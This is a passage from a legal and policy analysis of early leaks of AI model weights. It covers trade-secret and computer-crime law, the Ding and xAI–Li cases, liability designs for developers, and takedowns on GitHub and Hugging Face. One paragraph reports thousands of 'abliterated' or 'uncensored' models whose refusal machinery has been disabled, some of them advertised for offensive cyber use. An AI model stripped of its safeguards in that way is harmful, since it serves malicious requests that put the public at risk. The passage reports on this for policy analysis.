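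The owner must also take reasonable precautions, and a judge may expect more as the number of copies grows. Meta would have had a weak case over LLaMA because its licence was loose and its download link worked for strangers. A developer that logs access and requires two people to approve each copy would have much better evidence that its precautions were reasonable.

If a developer plans to publish its weights in 30 days, a leaker can argue that they were worth little as a trade secret. The developer could answer that it was selling hosted access in the meantime and that nobody else could offer the same model. Its loss might then be 30 days of exclusive sales. Trade-secret law gives little weight to the safety reasons for a delay, because the owner's loss does not include harm to the public, such as attacks on software that nobody had yet patched.

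Publication ends the secrecy but doesn't excuse the leaker, because the weights were still secret when the leaker uploaded them. The European Union and Britain define trade secrets in much the same way and give owners similar civil claims.

### Leakers who don't want money

The US crime of trade-secret theft requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, who may or may not be the leaker. An engineer who sells weights to a rival clearly meets this requirement, and one who posts them so that start-ups can build products without paying probably does too.

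It is much harder to convict someone who leaks a model to impress people on a message board or because they believe AI should be open. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who publishes a valuable model knows that businesses will use it. But knowing that something will happen is not the same as intending it, and no court has had to decide whether such knowledge is enough in a case about leaked weights. Someone who acts purely out of spite, and intends nobody to profit, does not commit the offence.

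Other laws do not have this gap. A US government employee who reveals a company's trade secret without authority must lose their job and can go to prison for up to a year, whatever their motive. This would apply to federal staff who leaked a model during a government review. Germany's trade-secret offence covers people who act to harm the owner, and carries up to three years in prison in ordinary cases. Britain has no general crime of trade-secret theft, but its National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years in prison for disclosing trade secrets for or on behalf of a foreign power.

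Breaking a release delay is not in itself a federal crime in the United States. The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so prosecutors would have to charge a person who leaked weights during the review with one of these older offences.

### Computer crime

An intruder who breaks into a developer's network and copies its weights commits a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Motive hardly matters and the law's $5,000 threshold is easy to meet, so the difficulty is identifying the intruder.

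When the leaker is an insider, the main difficulty for prosecutors is showing that the person lacked permission to access the weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. By the same reasoning, an engineer who is allowed to open the folder containing the weights does not commit this crime by copying them for a leak, but one who uses a colleague's password to open a forbidden folder does.

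California's computer-crime law is broader, and xAI relied on it against Li. A federal appeals court has read it to cover people who log in with a valid password and then take data without permission. The maximum penalty for that offence is three years' imprisonment and a $10,000 fine. In Britain, basic unauthorised access carries up to two years' imprisonment. EU countries must set a maximum sentence of at least two years for breaching a security measure to access a computer system.

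### The case against Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. In the spring of 2022, Ding began copying text from internal documents into a notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. By the following spring he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The charges against him concerned the hardware and software that Google uses to train models, not the weights of any model.

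Ding's lawyers told the jury that the documents were not trade secrets and that being a bad employee "is not a crime" (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and a company he was forming in China (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

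Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. Prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in April 2023, but their evidence of a link to the Chinese government dated from September 2023 or later. Chhabria wrote that even this evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors may find it easier to prove when a leaker formed the intent, because the upload is itself an unauthorised disclosure with a public date. An employee who copied weights for work and decided months later to leak them would still have formed the intent before the upload.

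The theft counts alone carried up to 70 years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing.

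The sentence seems to have been so far below the maximum partly because there was little demonstrable financial loss. US sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses, whether the thief caused them or only intended them. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had lost nothing and that Ding had never used the documents to build a product (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). Other defendants have fared worse. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on missile-detection technology and pleaded guilty to one count.

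A person who publishes weights could cause a much larger loss than Ding did, since every competitor would get the secret at once. That loss would also be easier for prosecutors to show. Motive would be harder to show than it was in Ding's case, where his presentations to investors were evidence that he wanted to start a company.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 and helped train Grok. According to the complaint, he copied confidential files from a company laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, just after he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI says that Li renamed and compressed the files, deleted system logs and later admitted the copying in a handwritten statement. The complaint does not specify whether the files included Grok's weights.

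On 2 September, the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion. The court let Li object to parts of the order that might force him to incriminate himself, which mattered because he also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). No charge against Li or final judgment in the suit is widely known.

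xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for good, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Asking a new recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarised the ruling.

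The order against Li could help only while the files were still in a few private accounts. If he had posted them publicly, searching his laptops would have achieved little. xAI acted quickly by the standards of litigation, but an upload would have been faster. The company noticed the copying after 17 days, sued after 34 and had its order after 39, by which time a 30-day delay would have ended.

### A student who passes on a gated copy

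Suppose a doctoral student at an American university receives an unreleased model for research and signs an agreement not to share it. The student sends the files to a friend at another university, who posts them online.

The student has broken the agreement, so the developer can sue for breach of contract. It can also sue for trade-secret theft, because the student disclosed the weights despite a duty to keep them secret. Under terms like those of the original LLaMA licence, both claims would be much weaker, and the student might argue that the licence allowed a copy for non-commercial research.

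The student is unlikely to be convicted of a crime. They wanted to help a friend's research, not to benefit anyone economically, and may not have expected the friend to publish the files. The developer had allowed the student to download the files, so the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably doesn't apply. The student is more likely to lose access to future models and face discipline at the university. If the friend had paid $500 to use the model in a start-up, the student could face up to ten years in prison, though a first offender would probably get far less.

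### A customer's employee who uploads one anonymously

Suppose a bank runs an unreleased model on its own servers, and one of its programmers posts the weights under a false name. This case resembles Mensch's account of the Mistral leak.

The developer's contract is with the bank, so the developer can sue the bank if the contract required it to protect the files. The developer can also sue the programmer for trade-secret theft if the programmer knew, or had reason to know, that the weights were confidential. A programmer who never saw the contract might deny this, but the denial would be less believable if the folder was restricted, the files carried a warning or the programmer used a false name.

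The programmer's messages could decide a criminal case. "You have to try this" suggests enthusiasm, but "now every start-up can have it for free" suggests the programmer intended to benefit others economically. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would matter only if the bank had not given the programmer access to the folder.

The developer may decide not to sue. A lawsuit would embarrass a paying customer and reveal how the developer distributes its models. If the model is old, the damages may not cover the legal fees.

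### Leakers who are unknown or abroad

A developer has to identify a leaker before any of these penalties can apply. A fingerprint and the recipient's access records may be enough. In the United States, the developer can also sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the hosting site to hand over the uploader's email and network addresses. This won't identify a leaker who used a throwaway account and hid their connection.

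Even a severe penalty deters less when the chance of punishment is small. If one leaker in 20 received Ding's sentence, the average punishment would be about 18 days in prison per leaker. Someone who doesn't expect to be caught may not consider the penalty at all.

Leakers abroad are even harder to punish. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia. France and Germany generally don't extradite their own citizens to the United States, though they can prosecute them at home. The United States can also sanction some foreign companies. On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including his company and an investment firm, MiraclePlus. The law it used covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft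 of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Such sanctions keep American investors away, which might worry a company that builds on stolen weights but would matter little to an anonymous hobbyist.

### Whistleblowers

Two legal protections for whistleblowers do not cover a person who posts a model on the internet, even to warn the public. US trade-secret law protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. California protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers.

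The EU's whistleblower directive sometimes protects people who go public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. But the whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing, which would be hard to argue for a leak of weights. If a developer had hidden a failed safety test, an employee could prove it with the test results, and publishing the model would make the dangerous system available to everyone.

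Staff may still doubt that they can speak up safely. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it had fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns about Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). That dispute did not involve a leak, but employees who expect to lose their jobs for an internal warning have less reason to try one before leaking. Protecting such warnings could therefore prevent some leaks by people whom the threat of prison would not deter.

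## What penalty should a developer face if its weights come out early?

A developer may publish weights before a delay ends, either on purpose or by mistake, as Microsoft did with WizardLM 2, or somebody else may leak them. A penalty that suits one of these cases may be unfair or useless in another. For example, a penalty that suits a company that broke a waiting period to beat a rival may be unfair to one that took every reasonable precaution and was still robbed by an intelligence service.

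No law in force in the European Union or the United States sets a waiting period for publishing weights, so none punishes a developer simply for publishing too soon. Existing penalties cover related failures, such as poor security or skipping a required risk assessment.

### What current rules punish

The EU AI Act comes closest to covering all three cases. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines that hold it. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These extra duties also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk. The Act's preamble lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers to consider.

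Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A developer that publishes a model without assessing it risks a fine, and so does one whose careless security lets someone else leak it. A developer that took adequate precautions and lost its weights anyway should not be fined.

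A developer might argue that the Act did not yet apply when its model leaked, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. This argument would be weak if the leak happened during a period of hosted access, when customers are already using the model, and stronger if only staff and testers had used it.

A leak that has not yet hurt anyone may also fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers harms such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

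California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. If a developer ignores its own precautions, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But developers write these precautions themselves, so they have an incentive to promise little. They have to report a leak only if it results in death or injury, so a leak like LLaMA's would probably go unreported.

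New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to report the theft or accidental release of weights if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

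A bill in the US Senate would impose much larger fines. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who had questioned Meta about LLaMA, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Anyone who deployed such a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill sets no waiting period and does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated could publish whenever it liked.

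The bill defines deployment as an action by the developer to give others access, including an open-source release. The definition does not mention intent, so it seems to cover an accidental upload. A leak by an intruder seems to fall outside the definition because the developer took no action. However, the bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a model as a developer, so a leaker who retrained the model before uploading it might owe the fine.

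It is also unclear how many days of violation one upload would cause. If the violation ended when the developer joined the programme, joining ten days late would cost $10 million. If it lasted as long as the weights stayed online, the fine might grow indefinitely. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a site that tracks bills, lists no action since the day the bill was introduced and sent to a Senate committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

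The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 has no statutory penalty for publishing early and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out. A developer that promised in a contract to wait could still be liable for breaking that promise.

| Rule | Deliberate early publication | Careless early publication | Leak by someone else |
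|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fine if the developer skipped its risk duties | Same, if negligent | Fine if poor security was at least negligent |
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million if the developer broke its framework or reporting duties | Same | Up to $1 million if it ignored its own security framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar; up to $3 million for repeat violations | Similar | Similar |
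| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, not law | At least $1 million a day if the developer is outside the testing programme | Apparently the same | Apparently nothing |
| US voluntary review | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The US government can also use export controls to put pressure on a developer. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

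This was an unusual use of export law. The department had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Publishing weights is much closer to an ordinary export, because people abroad can download them. But US export rules generally exempt published material.

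### The export control that exempted published weights

The United States once adopted an export control specifically for model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a category it called ECCN 4E091. It made exceptions for companies from 18 friendly countries, and the bureau would normally have refused applications for other destinations.

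The bureau's reasons resembled those for a delayed release. It wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the strongest weights spread around the world. It warned that if anyone diverted a set of weights "even once", further spread would be difficult to prevent.

Yet the control did not cover published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open models, for example to small groups researching safety, outweighed the risks for the time being. A developer that was refused a licence to send its weights to a Brazilian company could therefore have avoided the control by publishing them.

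The control had no practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau confirmed in the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that it had never enforced the old one.

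### Would leaked weights have counted as published?

The control relied on a general definition of "published" in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, which is still in force. Technology counts as published once anyone can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance from a public website.

On a literal reading, a torrent of leaked weights would qualify, because the definition does not mention the owner's permission. Controlling exports of a file that anyone can download would also achieve little. But the owner has not given up its rights, and a licence or a trade-secret claim might count as a restriction on further dissemination. A thief could also easily defeat a control if posting the files ended it. No court has settled the question for weights.

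The bureau also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. If a leaked model counted as published, one leak from a leading developer could have lifted the control on every weaker model, including those of rivals that had kept their weights secure.

The department could avoid this with a future rule that keeps weights under control even after someone publishes them without permission. The same regulation already treats files that let a computer-controlled machine make the frame of a gun this way. The control would do little, though, to stop people abroad from using copies they already had.

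### The pretended leak

A developer that wants to publish early can fake a leak of its weights, as some users suspected Mistral of doing. An employee could upload the files from an anonymous account and the company could express regret, but the delay would already be over.

Suppose that publishing early is worth $20 million to a developer because it attracts customers before a rival does. Suppose also that investigators can prove intent one time in ten, and that the developer pays nothing if they fail. On average, a fine of F costs the developer 0.1 × F. This exceeds the $20 million gain only if F is more than $200 million. Better evidence lowers the fine that is needed:

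| Chance of proving intent | Fine needed to outweigh a $20 million gain |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | More than $200 million |
| 25 per cent | More than $80 million |
| 50 per cent | More than $40 million |
| 100 per cent | More than $20 million |

Most existing and proposed penalties are far too small. If a developer has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $1 million penalty in California, the penalty costs it $100,000 on average. The minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have to run for more than 200 days to be large enough. The EU's maximum reaches €200 million only for a company with a turnover of about €6.7 billion.

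Very large fines can punish innocent developers and fail to deter start-ups that cannot pay them. If investigators wrongly found intent in one of every hundred genuine leaks, a $200 million fine would cost developers that suffered such leaks an average of $2 million each. Many start-ups also could not pay the full fine. A start-up with $50 million in total, including the gain from publishing, can lose at most $50 million. With a one-in-ten chance of being fined, its average loss would be $5 million, so publishing early would still be profitable.

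In the United States, a developer could also challenge a penalty for publication under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. A penalty for poor security would be easier to defend because it would not punish anyone for publishing.

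### Liability for any leak

Under the strictest standard, a developer would pay whenever its weights came out early, whoever was responsible. Similarly, American courts generally make a company that uses explosives pay for the damage even if it was careful.

The best argument for this standard is that the developer decides how many people hold the weights and how well to guard them, and knows much more about both than a regulator does. The standard also removes the reason to stage a leak. If the developer must pay $25 million whenever the weights come out early, it loses money by staging a leak worth $20 million to it, even when nobody can prove who was behind the leak.

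But a developer would also be fined for a theft by a leading intelligence service, and RAND thought in 2024 that no company could reliably prevent one. The standard might also discourage honesty. A developer could refuse to confirm that leaked files were genuine, which would leave defenders unsure what attackers had. If the fine also covered thefts in which the weights weren't published, a developer that discovered one could avoid a $25 million fine by not reporting it.

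A fine would probably lead developers to stop giving outside researchers full copies of the weights. In an earlier example, sending copies to ten testing organisations raised the number of holders from 50 to 200. At the same one-in-a-thousand risk of a leak per holder, the expected cost of a $25 million fine would rise from about $1.2 million to $4.5 million. The developer could avoid the extra $3.3 million by offering hosted access instead, which would improve security but rule out some tests.

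A single fine could bankrupt a small developer. Insurance would spread the cost, and insurers would have a reason to inspect their customers' security. They would struggle to set a fair price, though, because nobody knows how often weights leak.

### Liability only for poor security

The EU largely follows a second standard, under which a developer pays a penalty for a leak only if its security was inadequate. The best argument for this standard is that a penalty should change what developers do, and a fine can't change much at a company that has already taken every reasonable precaution. A regulator can also state its requirements in advance, such as approval by two people before anyone copies the weights, and check that developers meet them before anything leaks.

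This standard makes it harder to invent a convincing story for a staged leak. If the developer says an employee walked out with the files, it admits that its controls were weak and may be penalized for them. If it says its controls were excellent, investigators will ask how the files got past them.

The penalty gives developers reasons both for and against keeping honest records. Good records may clear a developer after a leak. But an engineer's memo about an unprotected server could lose the company its case, so managers may prefer that nobody writes such memos. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving developers a fixed time to repair any weakness they record.

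Whether developers kept sharing weights with researchers would depend on what the regulator considered careless. If it approved of sending marked copies to laboratories with specified protections, developers could share weights this way with some confidence. If it gave no guidance, their lawyers would probably tell them not to share.

Small developers would find the requirements harder to meet, because an outside security review takes up a much larger share of a 20-person company's budget than of Google's. Requirements could depend on how dangerous the model is, which would spare most small companies. A small company with a very dangerous model would still need strong security, since a thief gets the same model whatever the company's size.

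### A duty to report, with reduced penalties

A law could instead require developers to report leaks quickly and reduce the penalty for those that do. The best argument for this is that early warning limits the damage. Meta's download link still worked at least a day after the LLaMA torrent appeared. A prompt report would let other holders check their copies, websites remove the files before many people had downloaded them, and software makers release their patches sooner. Reports would also help researchers estimate how often delays fail.

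American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots who break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a safety programme run by NASA, but only if the violation was accidental.

A reduced penalty for prompt reporting encourages developers to admit leaks, but it also helps a developer that stages one, since it knows about the leak before anyone else and can report it within minutes. If a prompt report cut the $25 million fine to $5 million, a staged leak would again make a profit of $15 million. The law would therefore need a separate penalty, F, for proven intent. With a one-in-ten chance of proof, deterrence would require 0.1 × F + 0.9 × $5 million > $20 million, so F would have to exceed $155 million.

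If the protection for reporting leaks also covered researchers, a university that lost a laptop containing the weights could tell the developer the same evening without fearing a lawsuit. Even small developers could easily send a report. But a duty to report does not by itself make anyone guard the weights, because a careless developer could still meet it by reporting the leak.

A sensible law would probably hold developers liable for poor security, require them to report leaks, and punish deliberate publication much more heavily. Liability for any leak makes more sense for models so dangerous that nobody outside the developer should have a copy, because discouraging developers from sharing those models would be an advantage.

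### Telling a pretended leak from a real one

The developer controls most of the evidence about a leak. Its access logs might show who copied the files, but a company that stages a leak can edit its logs. A regulator could make developers send a checksum of each day's log to an outside body. If anyone altered an entry later, the log would no longer match its checksum. The checksum would not expose an entry that was false from the start.

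Fingerprints have a similar weakness, because a developer that marks each recipient's copy can upload one of those copies itself and blame the recipient whose mark it carries. An outside body could prevent this by adding the marks and sending out the copies, so that the developer never has any recipient's version.

The leaked files may offer clues about whether the developer staged the leak. An insider or intruder takes whatever they can reach, which may be an old or quantised version. A company that wants people to adopt its model would more likely release the newest version at full precision, with everything users need to run it. But LLaMA also leaked at full precision, and nobody has shown that Meta staged that leak, so this clue is weak by itself.

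Investigators could learn more from what the company did before and after the leak. It would be suspicious if the company had written an announcement or booked extra computing capacity for the day the files appeared, or if it then made no effort to find the leaker or have the files removed. A company might have innocent reasons for not pursuing the leak, however, such as the cost of a lawsuit.

Witnesses may provide the best evidence, since at least one person at the company must know about a staged leak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of a $200 million fine would be $20 million to $60 million, at least as much as the developer hoped to gain. A reward this large might tempt someone to invent evidence, so investigators would need to confirm a witness's account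 with messages or logs.

### Remedies other than fines

A regulator can reduce the profit from an early release without proving intent. For example, it could forbid the developer to license, advertise or sell services based on the leaked model until the planned release date, while still allowing safety warnings and fixes. Hobbyists would use the model anyway, but many businesses want a valid licence and technical support. A developer that was the victim of a leak would lose little, because it had not planned to publish the weights before that date. If the ban cut the gain from $20 million to $5 million, and the chance of proving intent were one in ten, the fine needed to deter an early release would fall from $200 million to $50 million.

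The developer could also pay a deposit at the start of the delay and get it back if the weights stayed private. This would solve the problem of companies that cannot pay a fine afterwards, but it would tie up money that a small developer may need.

After a leak caused by poor security, an order to fix the weakness may do more good than a fine. The regulator could require an outside audit, or allow only hosted access to the developer's next model until its planned release. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. This would stop the developer from selling hosted access in the EU, but it would not recover the leaked weights.

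Fines on a company fall mainly on its shareholders, who may have known nothing about a staged leak. A law could instead make a named executive sign each leak report. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency about an important fact is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. An executive who staged a leak would have to confess in the report or commit a crime by signing a false one.

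## Can the law stop people from passing on leaked weights?

Few of the people who spread leaked weights have a contract with the developer, and many live abroad. In the United States, the developer's quickest legal tool is a copyright takedown notice, a request that a website remove material that infringes the sender's copyright.

### Meta's notices in March 2023

Meta began sending notices within days of the LLaMA leak. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted part of one online and warned users not to upload the weights. The notice probably concerned a user's copy on Hugging Face, because Delangue runs that site and the notice referred to a "published model", although Vice reported that the copy was on GitHub.

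Meta (2023) sent GitHub another notice on 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared. The notice listed one repository (a project's folder of files), which held Shawn Presser's download program *llama-dl*. The weights were on other servers, so Meta's agent, OpSec Online, objected to "facilitating the downloading" of LLaMA as well as to hosting it.

OpSec had looked at some of the forks and believed that all or most of them also infringed Meta's copyright. Because there were more than 100, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. This saved Meta the work of listing them one by one, as Anlatan had done after the NovelAI leak. GitHub could remove a convenient way to get LLaMA, but CyberScoop had already found the model in several torrents.

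At the end of March, someone drafted a counter-notice, a formal objection meant to get GitHub to restore *llama-dl*. The draft argued that most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain, that nobody can own the facts and ideas a model learns, and that weights are the functional product of calculations. The first argument is mistaken because text that anyone can read online may still be under copyright. The last is stronger, and legal scholars have made it too. The draft had blanks for the sender's name and address, and it is unclear whether anyone sent it.

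Meta's use of copyright also drew criticism. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarised a Business Insider report that Meta was using copyright to protect its own model while opposing other people's copyright claims. These positions can be consistent, because a company may own its work and still have a right to train on other people's books. But a developer that says training extracts only facts and patterns from books will find it harder to claim that the resulting weights are its own creative work.

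### How a US takedown works

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website can avoid liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. The sender must identify the copyrighted work and the material that allegedly infringes it, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. No judge checks the claim before the material is removed. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* says the company mostly checks only whether a notice meets the law's minimum requirements.

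If the user sends a counter-notice, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the claimant reports that it has sued. Hugging Face gives the claimant 14 US business days to take legal action, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. If weights leak on day 3 of a 30-day delay, Hugging Face removes them that day, and the uploader objects on day 4, the files could be back online around day 24.

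To send a counter-notice, a user must give their name and address and accept the authority of a US court. An anonymous leaker is unlikely to send one, but a downloader who sincerely believes that nobody owns the weights might.

The developer would then have to sue to keep the files offline. If the work is American, the developer generally cannot sue until the US Copyright Office has registered the copyright or refused to. The developer would have to explain what a human had created in the weights, and might prefer to let the files return rather than risk an unfavourable answer.

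Trade-secret law has no similar takedown procedure, and it is a weak basis for suing an American website over a user's upload. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what users post. Intellectual property claims are an exception, but Congress specified that the federal trade-secret law does not count as an intellectual property law for this purpose. A developer without a valid copyright would therefore depend mainly on the website's cooperation or on a court order against the uploader.

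### Who owns the copyright in weights?

US copyright law requires a human author. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but the program sets the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may well fall outside copyright because no human directly writes them. Their function also makes copyright harder to claim, because copyright protects creative expression and not the way a machine works.

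US law protects object code, the machine-readable form of an ordinary program, even though it looks as meaningless to a human reader as model weights do. But object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody first writes a readable version of a model's weights.

A developer could answer that it chose the training data, method and settings, much as a photographer chooses the subject, angle and light. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether such choices are enough. The comparison is imperfect because a photographer can usually foresee the picture, but no engineer can foresee the value of any particular weight.

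Other people may have a claim to part of the model. If a model can recite a novel, its weights may contain a compressed copy of that novel. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US copyright statute does not settle whether weights count as a copy of the works used in training. It suggests that weights may count as a copy of a work if someone can reliably reproduce the work from them. A novelist might then be able to have leaked weights removed even if the developer could not, but the same argument would also threaten the official release.

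A developer has a much stronger legal claim if the leak includes other material, such as its program code or written instructions. Anlatan complained to GitHub about both a model and code, so GitHub had good reason to act even if the law didn't protect the weights.

### What a website can do without a court

A website can remove leaked weights without deciding who owns them. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require uploaders to have the right to post their files. The terms also let the company remove content at its sole discretion and close accounts with or without a reason. Its content policy, dated April 2025, lists both removal and account closure as well. Losing an account may worry a programmer with a public reputation, but an anonymous leaker can open another one.

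A website can also search for further copies. If the developer provides a checksum of the leaked file, the site can block every identical upload. The checksum reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can safely provide it during a delay. But quantising the model or converting it to another format changes the checksum. To catch those versions, the site would have to compare the weights themselves, as the Stanford researchers did with miqu, and it would need a copy to do so. If only part of the model had leaked, a developer that supplied the rest would be giving the full weights to one more organisation.

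Searching a large site is feasible. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for hidden malware on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories, and Hugging Face disabled them. If an outsider can check the whole site for malicious files, the company could probably check it for known checksums.

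Developers who find their leaked weights on Hugging Face would be safer privately emailing Hugging Face's copyright address than using the site's "report" button. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the button opens a public discussion, which could advertise the leaked files during a delay.

### How Hugging Face has used its powers

Hugging Face has left some leaked models online, including miqu, which Mistral did not ask it to remove. The company has been more involved with models that people have altered to answer harmful requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026. Abliterating a model means disabling the internal machinery that makes it refuse requests.

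Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed for breaking into computers or writing malicious code, but removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily break that rule. In early October, the company took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". In November the uploader still had an account and was offering other models without safeguards. Other users' models also remained online, including one that its makers described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one of these models.

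Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which the policy also forbids. Hugging Face may treat a developer's complaint about stolen weights more urgently, because the owner is easy to identify and may sue. But its record gives little reason to expect it to find a leaked model without being told.

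US copyright law does not require websites to search for infringing files. The EU's Digital Services Act does not require a general search either, but it does require websites to let people report any illegal content, which could include a stolen trade secret. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) raises the possibility that US courts could hold websites liable for foreseeable and preventable harm from the models they store, but warns that this could discourage companies from offering an essential service. A narrower duty to block identical copies after a confirmed leak would be less burdensome.

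### Removed models move elsewhere

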